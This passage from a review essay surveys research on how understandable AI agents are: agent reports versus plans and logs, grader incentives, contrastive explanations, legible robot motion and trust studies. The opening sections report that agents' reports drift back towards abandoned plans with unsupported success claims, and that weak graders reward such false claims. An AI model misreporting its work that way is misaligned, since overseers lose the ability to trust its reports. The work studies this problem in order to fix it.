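The share of a report that fits the plan or the log is the length of the longest series of reported steps that also appears there in the same order, divided by the number of reported steps. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and test it. Instead, it reads, edits, reads again and edits again, then reports that it edited and tested the file. Both reported steps fit the plan, but only the edit fits the log, so the index is the plan share minus the log share, 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A positive score means that the report resembles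 the plan more than what happened.

Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median index of how much reports favoured the plan was zero, so reports did not generally favour it. The index tended to rise as agents' actions departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon a plan, their reports drift back towards it.

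Part of this pattern follows from how the index is defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so no report can fit the plan better than it fits the log, and the index cannot rise above zero. The more of the plan an agent drops, the higher the index can go, even if the agent has no tendency to favour the plan in its report. A comparison with randomly generated reports would show how much of the correlation remains after accounting for this effect. The finding is plausible, and the examples of unsupported claims are consistent with it, but the correlation probably overstates it.

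Developers were no more likely to correct an agent's work when the agent had departed from its plan, and an agent that changes its approach after reading the code may be doing its job well. Departing from the plan was not a fault in itself, but a report that hides the change is a problem for the reader.

### Training agents to report honestly

Ordinary training may reward agents for inaccurate reports, though developers could try to train them to write more accurate ones. Suppose a grader reads an agent's final report and gives it 1 point if the task appears to have succeeded and 0.3 points if the agent admits that it failed. A false claim of success earns 1 point if the grader believes it and nothing if the grader catches it. When the task has failed, an honest report earns more on average than a false one only if the grader catches over 70% of false claims.

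Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model as a judge, and it rejected 26 of the 63 unsupported claims (41%). If a grader like that were used in training, a false claim would earn an average of 0.59 points, nearly twice as much as an honest admission, so training would push the agent towards false reports. A stronger grader with full access to the log would probably catch more false claims.

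Developers can reduce an agent's incentive to misreport its work by scoring the report separately from the work itself. The agent would earn points for succeeding at the task and for describing the result accurately, so it would lose nothing by admitting a failure. The developer still needs a way to know what really happened, such as planting faults in advance or checking the report against the log. Otherwise, the agent may learn to write whatever the grader finds convincing. It may also learn to admit only the kinds of fault that the grader looks for.

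Even a well-trained agent can report only the problems it has noticed. If the clinic's agent did not notice that L-20 and N-21 were different products, it would report that the order had gone through as planned, and someone would have to compare the two codes to find the mistake.

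## Intelligibility: explaining actions in terms people use

If the clinic's agent had compared the two product codes, it might have reported "item mismatch N-21/L-20, substitution flag true". That message would be honest and easy to check, but a receptionist could read it without learning that the gloves contained latex. An intelligible message would use the terms people ordinarily use to explain what somebody did, which psychologists know a good deal about.

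### Beliefs, desires and preferences

When a customer takes out a wallet in front of a cashier, anyone watching sees a person who wants to pay, although only a large object handling a small one is visible. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) uses this example to describe the framework people use to interpret behaviour, in which they treat others as agents whose beliefs and desires guide their actions. People apply this framework so readily that they extend it to computers and even to triangles moving on a screen.

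A desire is the end somebody is pursuing, and a belief is about how to reach it. A nurse goes to the stockroom because she wants gloves and believes they are there. Knobe and Malle point out that people also explain intentional actions by what somebody values. The nurse might take the nitrile gloves because she prefers them to vinyl.

Explaining a program's actions in terms of beliefs and desires means taking Dennett's intentional stance, which does not require the program to have a mind. These terms are useful because the listener can learn from them what would have changed the action. For example, if an agent ordered nitrile gloves because it "believed" the vinyl ones would arrive late, it would probably have considered the vinyl ones if they had been due sooner.

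According to Malle, people consider an action intentional when the person acting wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to do it, had the skill and was aware of doing it. By this standard, the clinic's agent ordered gloves intentionally but did not intentionally order latex ones, because its goal was latex-free gloves.

When a manager asks an agent "Why did you order latex gloves?", the true answer is a cause rather than one of the agent's goals, because the order allowed substitutes and the supplier substituted latex. Dennett calls the question about purpose "what for?" and the question about cause "how come?". Planets, unlike ball bearings, are not round for a purpose, so only "how come?" applies to them. An agent that answers every "why" question with a purpose will sometimes have to make one up.

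### Why one thing instead of another

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative they have in mind, which Miller (2017) calls the foil. Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, covered more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and found broad support for this idea.

One of Miller's examples is a program that identifies small creatures in photographs from a few features:

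| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

The right explanation for a decision depends on the alternative the user has in mind. Suppose a program labels a photograph "bee". If a user asks why it is a bee instead of a fly, the answer is that it has a stinger and four wings. Its six legs and five compound eyes also helped the program identify it, but a fly has those too. If the user asks why it is a bee instead of a spider, all of these features are relevant.

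People seldom want an explanation to list every difference between two things. In a dialogue Miller invented, a program explains why a creature is a spider instead of a beetle by mentioning only its eight legs, though the two also differ in their eyes and wings. People routinely pick one or two causes out of many and expect others to do the same. Miller warns that cognitive biases affect which causes they pick, so an explanation that satisfies people may still leave out something important.

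A contrastive question can also be easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with the point that the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, and can give a complete answer without knowing every cause. This helps with language models, because nobody can list every cause of what they do.

Miller also found that statistics don't satisfy people who ask "why". If the clinic's agent justified its choice by saying that most similar orders are for nitrile gloves, the manager would still not know why they are.

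Explaining is also a social activity, in which the explainer considers what the listener already believes. Because the teacher already knew that the pupils came from out of state, the explainer only had to say that this affected the price. An agent that does not know what its user knows has to guess, and it often has to guess the foil too, because people tend not to state it.

### How an agent can work out a contrastive answer

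Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, turned these ideas into an algorithm. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. A BDI agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans, like the rational agents that Fisher and colleagues proposed to verify, and its programmer arranges the goals and plans in a tree. Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches coffee by choosing one of three plans:

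- Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card. The agent gets a card (its own or a colleague's), goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee.
- Office coffee is free and decent, but a colleague called Ann has to be in her office. The agent goes to the office, gets a coffee pod and gets the coffee.
- Shop coffee is good but expensive, and requires money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.

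On this occasion Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. Somebody then asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

To answer, the algorithm starts at that action and moves up the tree, collecting three kinds of explanatory factor. One kind is desires, which are the goals above the action. The algorithm skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".

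Beliefs include the conditions that made the action possible, such as having a card, and the conditions that ruled out other plans, such as Ann being out. They also include whatever the agent's earlier actions required, except conditions the agent brought about itself. An agent explaining why it bought coffee at the shop need not mention that it was at the shop, because it went there to buy coffee.

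Valuings are preferences. If the agent could have taken another option, the algorithm infers that the agent preferred the one it took.

For the coffee agent, this produces six factors. The algorithm then uses the words "instead of getting a colleague's card" to filter them. It finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate, here the choice of card. It removes the factors above that point, because they would also have been true if the agent had taken the colleague's card.

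| Full answer | Kind of factor | Kept in the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| I want kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| A staff card is available | Belief | No |
| Ann is not in her office | Belief | No |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |
| I have my own card | Belief | Yes |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |

The filter also removes whatever the agent's earlier actions required. Winikoff reasons that people ask about the first action that surprises them, so they have probably accepted everything before it.

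How much shorter the answer gets depends on the foil. If the person asks "instead of going to the shop", the two paths separate at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors, including the agent's preference for its own card, which has nothing to do with the shop. If the person names no foil, the algorithm considers every action that could have replaced this one and keeps any factor that passes the filter for at least one of them, which for the coffee agent is again all six.

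The agent's preference for its own card also explains little, because the algorithm infers that preference from the choice it is meant to explain. Programmers can make the explanation more informative by recording in the tree how each option affects things the agent values, such as cost or quality.

Winikoff tested how much shorter contrastive answers usually are by generating 1,000 random trees, with settings based on a published 22-node tree for a robot that makes pancakes, and comparing the full and contrastive answers for every action and every possible foil. A contrastive answer can never be longer than the full one, because the filter only removes factors, and it was much shorter for complicated decisions. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length even as the full answer grew. Contrastive answers were also much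 shorter for two trees that Winikoff had not generated, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

These answers are faithful because the algorithm takes them from the same tree the agent acts on. A language-model agent has no such tree. For other kinds of agent, Winikoff suggests developers could build a model from the agent's observed behaviour and attribute beliefs and intentions to it. The explanations would be only as accurate as that model.

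### How people responded to the answers

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people recruited online, and analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three short scenarios about each of two systems, a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and the rest saw none.

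In one scenario, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation is "I did this because I do not have a mixer". The full explanation adds that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes, which readers could have guessed.

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced clearly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that explanations can lower trust when they are too long or too complex.

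At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula, which explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air. Winikoff thinks many participants had not considered tossing it. They may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, and only the full explanation mentioned that the first side was ready.

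The other scenario probably had the same problem. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that the drone could not start charging because it was not yet at the station. This explanation left out the low battery, which most people would have wanted to know about. Winikoff recommends letting people name the foil themselves.

The results are tentative because each group had only about 35 people. The difference in trust for the drone was borderline significant (p = 0.04) in a study that made about 40 comparisons. Contrastive explanations made people feel that they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios, and people did not rate the quality of these explanations any higher. People who trusted technology more in general also tended to trust each system more (correlations of 0.52 and 0.38).

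The scenarios were also simple, with only about three to seven factors in the full explanations, whereas contrastive answers shorten explanations most when there are more than ten. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so higher trust in them was appropriate, but the experiment could not show whether contrastive explanations help people notice a bad decision. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why", though they did help people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss.

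A contrastive answer can be true and still leave out the fault. If the clinic's manager asked why the agent chose N-21 instead of V-08, the agent would correctly reply that V-08 would arrive too late. To learn about the latex, the manager would have to ask why the order allowed substitutes instead of forbidding them, and few people would think to ask that until the wrong gloves had arrived.

### Making a goal clear through movement

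People can also infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without any explanation, and designers can make this easier. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's movements. A movement is predictable if it matches what people who already know the robot's goal would expect, and legible if people who don't know the goal can work it out from the movement.

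Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart on a shelf, and a robot's hand starts 50 cm in front of the midpoint between them. If the hand heads straight for the right-hand cup, it is only 4 cm to the right of centre after moving 20 cm forward. Starting this way would add only about 2.5 cm to the route to the left-hand cup, so an observer can't be sure which cup the robot is reaching for.

If the hand instead swings out to 12 cm right of centre, the detour would add about 9.5 cm to a trip to the left-hand cup but only 2.4 cm to a trip to the right-hand one. An observer who assumes that the robot moves efficiently can then be fairly confident that it is reaching for the right-hand cup. Dragan and colleagues model observers in much this way, and their experiments confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. Here, the wide swing shows the goal sooner, but it is not the path people would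 expect.

Exaggerating a robot's movement helps people identify its goal only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, set a limit on how far the robot could depart from the expected path. People identified its goal better when it stayed within that limit. Larger departures confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that both legible and predictable robot motion improved performance, fluency and people's trust or comfort on a task shared by a person and a robot. A planner that can calculate which movements reveal its goal can also use the same mathematics to produce deceptive motion that suggests a false goal.

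Software agents could also act in ways that reveal their goals early. A purchasing agent could put the gloves in the basket before filling in the delivery details, so anyone watching sees the product in time to object. The robot experiments do not show how well this would work on a screen.

### Predicting what an agent will do next

Someone who understands an agent should be able to predict what it will do in a new case. Researchers can test this by showing a person a question and the agent's answer, then changing the question and asking what the agent will answer. If an explanation of the original answer improves understanding, people who have read it should predict the new answer more accurately than people who haven't. Researchers call an explanation's ability to help people make such predictions counterfactual simulatability.

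Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of the most that was possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

The new question has to be close to the original. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. A reader can't predict from this explanation alone whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

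*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which people found language models' explanations of their own answers very convincing. But how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model's behavior.

Mayne and colleagues obtained better results with newer models. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other language models then predicted that model's judgement of a case that differed in at most two features. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from each of the 18 models improved the predictions, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

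However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight ahead, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and the men died again, although its stated principle would have led people to expect it to continue straight ahead.

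Much of the benefit came from information that another model could supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease, rather than from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, or about nine-tenths as large. The differences were even smaller for the other four families.

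Explanations seem less useful when a model does something odd. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator to find unexpected behaviour in models' responses to a wide range of prompts, including real user requests. The investigator then changed details of the prompt to see which ones affected the behaviour.

For example, the model Gemma 3 had to explain the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only one of 30. Gemma had apparently treated the inputs as a maximum and a minimum because of their names.

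Karvonen and colleagues asked two models to explain their own unexpected behaviour, then tested whether the explanations helped five predictor models judge which changes to the prompt would matter. The explanations did not help. Training the two models on the investigator's findings made their explanations improve weaker predictors' judgments but worsen stronger predictors' judgments, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

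Tools that read a model's activations did no better, including the natural language autoencoder that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant detail in the prompt and the model's behaviour. But in cases where changing the detail changed the behaviour, the descriptions identified the detail as the cause only 0.6% of the time.

The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks. A description of a patient contains a few features, all plausibly relevant, while a long prompt contains many details, and the one that matters may be as unlikely as a variable name. People mostly ask for explanations when an agent surprises them, and Karvonen and colleagues' test is closer to that situation. But they selected unexpected behaviour, so their result provides little evidence about routine decisions.

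The form of an explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about short passages. A larger model then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning a model wrote before its answer raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while seeing an explanation the model wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4.

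Quoting the sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote this kind of evidence as more fluent prose, the gain fell to about 2 points, so more fluent writing did not make the explanation more useful. As in Mayne and colleagues' results, part of the benefit depended little on which model was being predicted. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points to predictions of Llama 3's answers and an average of 18 points to predictions of the other two models' answers.

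All three of these 2026 studies used language models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

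GPT-4 was an old model by then, and the study was too small to measure a two-point difference precisely. Participants may also have felt more confident partly because they were seeing each question again. Still, the mismatch suggests that explanations can make people surer of their predictions without making the predictions much better. A language model that Hong and Roth used as a predictor agreed with the participants only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so results from model predictors are weak evidence about people.

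The participants' comments suggest that people predicted GPT-4's answers well when an explanation stated a rule that applied to the new question, and less well when it contained a persuasive detail that did not affect the answer. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger.

The clinic could test its understanding of the agent before relying on it. A manager could write down what the agent will do with a $480 order that costs $35 to deliver, then try the order on a test copy of the supplier's system. If the manager expects the agent to ask for approval but it places the order, the manager has found the gap in the $500 rule without needing an explanation. The manager can then ask a contrastive question, using the expected action as the foil: "Why did you place the order instead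 of asking me?"

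## What happens when too little or too much is shown

The clinic's manager has asked about one decision and needs to know only that the $500 check leaves out delivery. If the agent answers "the order was within the rules", the manager learns too little to fix anything. If it sends its whole log, the manager may never find the relevant line.

### Three levels of information about a grade

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec found early evidence that trust can be highest at a middle level of transparency. The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and corrected grades.

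Kizilcec looked for the same pattern in an online course where learners graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or unreliable graders. Learners also graded their own essays, which showed what they expected to get. Each learner then saw a final grade with one of three amounts of information, assigned at random:

- Low: one sentence saying that the grade came from the learner's peers
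- Medium: a short paragraph saying that the algorithm had corrected for peers' bias and accuracy, and naming the statistical method
- High: the same paragraph, along with each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it

On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted learners as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

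| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 39 | 34 | 30 |
| Trust among disappointed learners | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Trust among other learners | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading less than other learners did at the low and high levels of transparency, but not at the medium level. Kizilcec suggests that people who get the grade they expected have little reason to read the explanation closely, while disappointed people look for a justification and find one in a fair procedure. Showing them the original grades as well may confuse them or draw their attention back to the result.

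The evidence for a peak is weaker than it looks in the table. Across all 103 learners, the amount of information had no clear effect on trust, and Kizilcec did not directly test whether disappointed learners trusted the grading less at the high level than at the medium one. The published statistics imply that only about 15 disappointed learners saw the high level. They trusted the grading about as much as disappointed learners who saw a single sentence, so the extra detail seems to have cancelled the benefit of the paragraph but done little further harm.

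A more basic limit is that Kizilcec measured how much people trusted the grading, not whether that trust was deserved. Suppose five peers give an essay 5, 9, 10, 10 and 11. The average is 9, but the algorithm corrects for the first grader's harshness and returns a 10. A learner who hoped for 13 may see the 5 and decide that the process is arbitrary, even though the algorithm has already adjusted for it. In another case, a learner may see that the algorithm has lowered a fair grade, and be right to trust it less. Both reactions would lower the average trust score. The medium paragraph may also have reassured people more than it informed them, since few could have judged whether an "expectation maximization algorithm" was a good way to grade essays.

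### What people miss when they know too little

A disappointed learner who sees only one sentence cannot tell whether the essay was weak, the peers were harsh or the software failed. The first calls for rewriting the essay, the second for appealing the grade and the third for reporting a bug.

A person who does not know what caused an error cannot tell which other work to doubt. People tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed participants the model's worst predictions last. Some loss of trust is sensible, but it can spread to work that the fault does not affect. Suppose the clinic's agent places 100 orders a month, and five of them allow substitutes. After the mistake with the gloves, a manager who knows only that an order went wrong might read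 all 100 summaries, at a cost of about $133 in time. A manager who knows that the substitution caused the mistake could read only the summaries of those five orders, for less than $7.

People also fill gaps in what they are shown with assumptions, usually that the system will act as a sensible person would. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to guess the price a model would predict for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Those who could not see how the model worked guessed too low. They had apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the odd combination, as an estate agent would, but it handled each feature separately. An assumption like this is harder to deal with than a surprise, because nothing prompts the person to ask about it.

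### When working memory fills up

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and a common estimate of its capacity is about four items. An explanation can overload it when people have to combine many details at once. A long explanation does not necessarily do this, since a reader can take in one sentence and move on.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. Some had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight facts. Half of each group could also see the model's formula.

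The smaller formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed starting figure. A person could work out its prediction with two multiplications, and people who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. The larger formula needed eight multiplications, and people who saw it were the worst at guessing, behind even those who saw no formula. Their own price estimates were also the furthest from the model's and the least accurate when compared with what the flats had sold for.

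This pattern appeared in two experiments, though the researchers looked for it only after seeing the results. Participants also received a flat fee, so some may not have bothered with the arithmetic. A larger bonus made people more careful in the maze experiments.

Explanations that take more mental effort can still help people. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared written reasons from a language model with the same kind of reasons drawn as a graph. On verbal problems, people found the graphs more work and less satisfying, yet they over-trusted the model less and corrected more of its errors. On visual puzzles, people also found the graphs more work, but rated them more satisfying and helpful, while their trust became less accurate. People may have spent the extra effort checking the reasons on the verbal problems and admiring the display on the visual puzzles. An agent's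 developer could not have learned which graphs helped by asking users which they liked.

### How detail hides a mistake

People often want to see how a model works so that they can catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a pricing model's formula corrected its price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom flat less than people who could not. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two additional bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, although few buyers would pay that much for them in a one-bedroom flat.

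The result held among 1,250 people in the first experiment and 750 in a second, which reduced prices to the American average. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. They may have been more likely to notice that the flat was unusual because they had already looked at it. They also started from their own estimates, whereas people in the earlier experiments had first guessed the model's prediction. Those who could see the formula guessed a high figure, which may have pulled up their own estimates.

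A fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less, so the guessing step could not fully explain the effect. Half the participants also saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

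Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably distracted people from the flat itself. The warning's effect supports this, but a warning would have helped anyone who had overlooked the third bathroom, whatever the reason. People may also have noticed the bathrooms and accepted the high price because the formula seemed to justify it. Eye-tracking could help separate these explanations by showing whether people who saw the formula spent less time looking at the number of bedrooms.

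The experiments used one simple model and people with no special knowledge of property. They also show why transparency is still useful to people who build and test models. The researchers chose the three-bathroom flat because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue bathrooms, but showing users the same formula made it harder for them to notice that fault in a particular case.

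An agent's log could have the same effect. A manager who reads seven correct steps about nitrile gloves may be less likely to notice "L-20" in the eighth. A one-line warning that the product code changed after the order would serve the same purpose as the one about the flat.

### When detail gives people reasons for doubt

Detail can also make people trust a good system less. The larger property formula subtracted money for each additional room. This was a reasonable statistical correction, because a flat with more rooms usually has more bedrooms, which the formula had already counted. But a buyer who saw it could easily mistake it for an error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this may have led people to follow the model less closely. Winikoff likewise found two scenarios in which a full explanation left people less confident in a system's action than no explanation did.

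As with disclosing the use of AI, the lost confidence matters only if the system deserved it. A manager who sees 30 harmless error messages in a log may abandon an agent that handled them all correctly. Too much information can also make people rely more on a wrong answer, as the property formula did. Designers who watch only for falling trust would miss this second harm, because users would seem satisfied.

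### Explanations that persuade without informing

People may accept an answer more readily just because it comes with reasons. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies had made explanations look better than they were. In one study, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people follow it more, even a false explanation, would have improved their results.

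Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some saw both of these plus an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

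On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations produced no clear gain in the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

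Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5%. Most people could see these mistakes without help, and may have learned to be wary of the AI. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can check the answer.

Bansal and colleagues also tested an AI that, when its confidence was low, highlighted evidence for the other answer as well as its own. People then agreed less with its doubtful answers, but they did not make significantly better decisions. A person who doubts a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

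*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people also find an answer more convincing when its explanation is longer. The researchers asked 301 people to read language models' answers to general knowledge and academic questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

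When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one about 59–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

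In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The shortest had a median of nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence. The next longest added a brief reason (24–34 words), and the longest ran to 64–115 words. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the longest explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference small enough to be chance.

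The wording had a more useful effect. People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were considerably more accurate. However, their own answers to the questions did not improve. Like the people in Bansal and colleagues' study, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one.

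These models were weak by current standards, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. A newer agent would give people fewer wrong answers to accept, but that would not make people better at recognising the remaining ones, and people who rarely see mistakes get less practice at finding them.

The evidence that giving a reason persuades people is stronger than the evidence that a longer reason persuades them more. In Steyvers and colleagues' data, the effect of adding a short reason had stronger statistical support than the effect of replacing a short reason with a long one. Chen and colleagues found no difference between brief and extensive reasoning in their hiring experiment. Cutting an agent's explanation from 100 words to 30 is therefore unlikely to remove most of its persuasive effect.

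Current models often produce reasoning much longer than any of these explanations. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) reports that people in a study by Fernandes and colleagues, *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), gave more favourable ratings when they saw reasoning traces but did not perform better. This agrees with the older experiments, although results from set questions may not apply when people supervise an agent for hours. Part of the difficulty is following such a trace. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that people summarised a model's reasoning less well from the raw text than from a structured display.

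### Whether better understanding raises trust

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found that people could understand an algorithm much better without trusting it more, although designers often expect understanding to increase trust. They asked 199 people to study an algorithm that decided which applicants to admit to a master's degree. A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered. The other groups used one of four interfaces, which either showed or hid how the algorithm weighed each fact, and either let people change an applicant's details or had them browse fixed examples.

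Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of three applicants had the best chance of admission. The control group got an average of 4.6 right.

| Interface | More right answers than control | Extra minutes | Difference in trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shown, details adjustable | 2.9 | 7.1 | 0.05 |
| Weights hidden, details adjustable | 2.3 | 5.2 | 0.24 |
| Weights shown, fixed examples | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
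| Weights hidden, fixed examples | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.02 |

Understanding clearly improved with every interface except the last. No difference in trust was statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of half a point.

Showing the weights improved people's test scores but did not make them feel they understood the algorithm better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weights showed people how complicated the algorithm was, or took so much effort to read that people lost confidence. A developer who had relied on people's ratings of their own understanding would have concluded that showing the weights was useless.

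Participants' comments help explain why trust did not change. Some objected to a machine making such a decision at all. Others thought that an algorithm would miss exceptional cases, or wanted to argue their case to a person. Learning how the algorithm weighed test scores could not resolve these objections, and may sometimes have confirmed them. A few people were also put off by "mystery variables", facts whose names the researchers had hidden for the quiz.

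Other experiments have found that explanations raise trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw charts of how an AI had reached its decisions, with or without a written explanation by a language model. The text increased people's trust in the AI and their sense that they understood it, and the increase in felt understanding partly accounted for the increase in trust. But the researchers measured perceived understanding, so the text may have made people feel informed without teaching them much. This cannot fully explain why the result differs from Cheng and colleagues', because their adjustable interfaces also increased felt understanding. People may be more willing to change their minds about a chart than about whether a machine should decide who gets into university.

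Trust sometimes rises even at the highest level of information. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a loan-approval exercise in which average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.98 with no explanation to 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one fitted to the context and 4.22 with an interactive one. The interactive explanation may have avoided overload because people could choose what to look at, whereas everyone at the high level in Kizilcec's experiment saw every grade.

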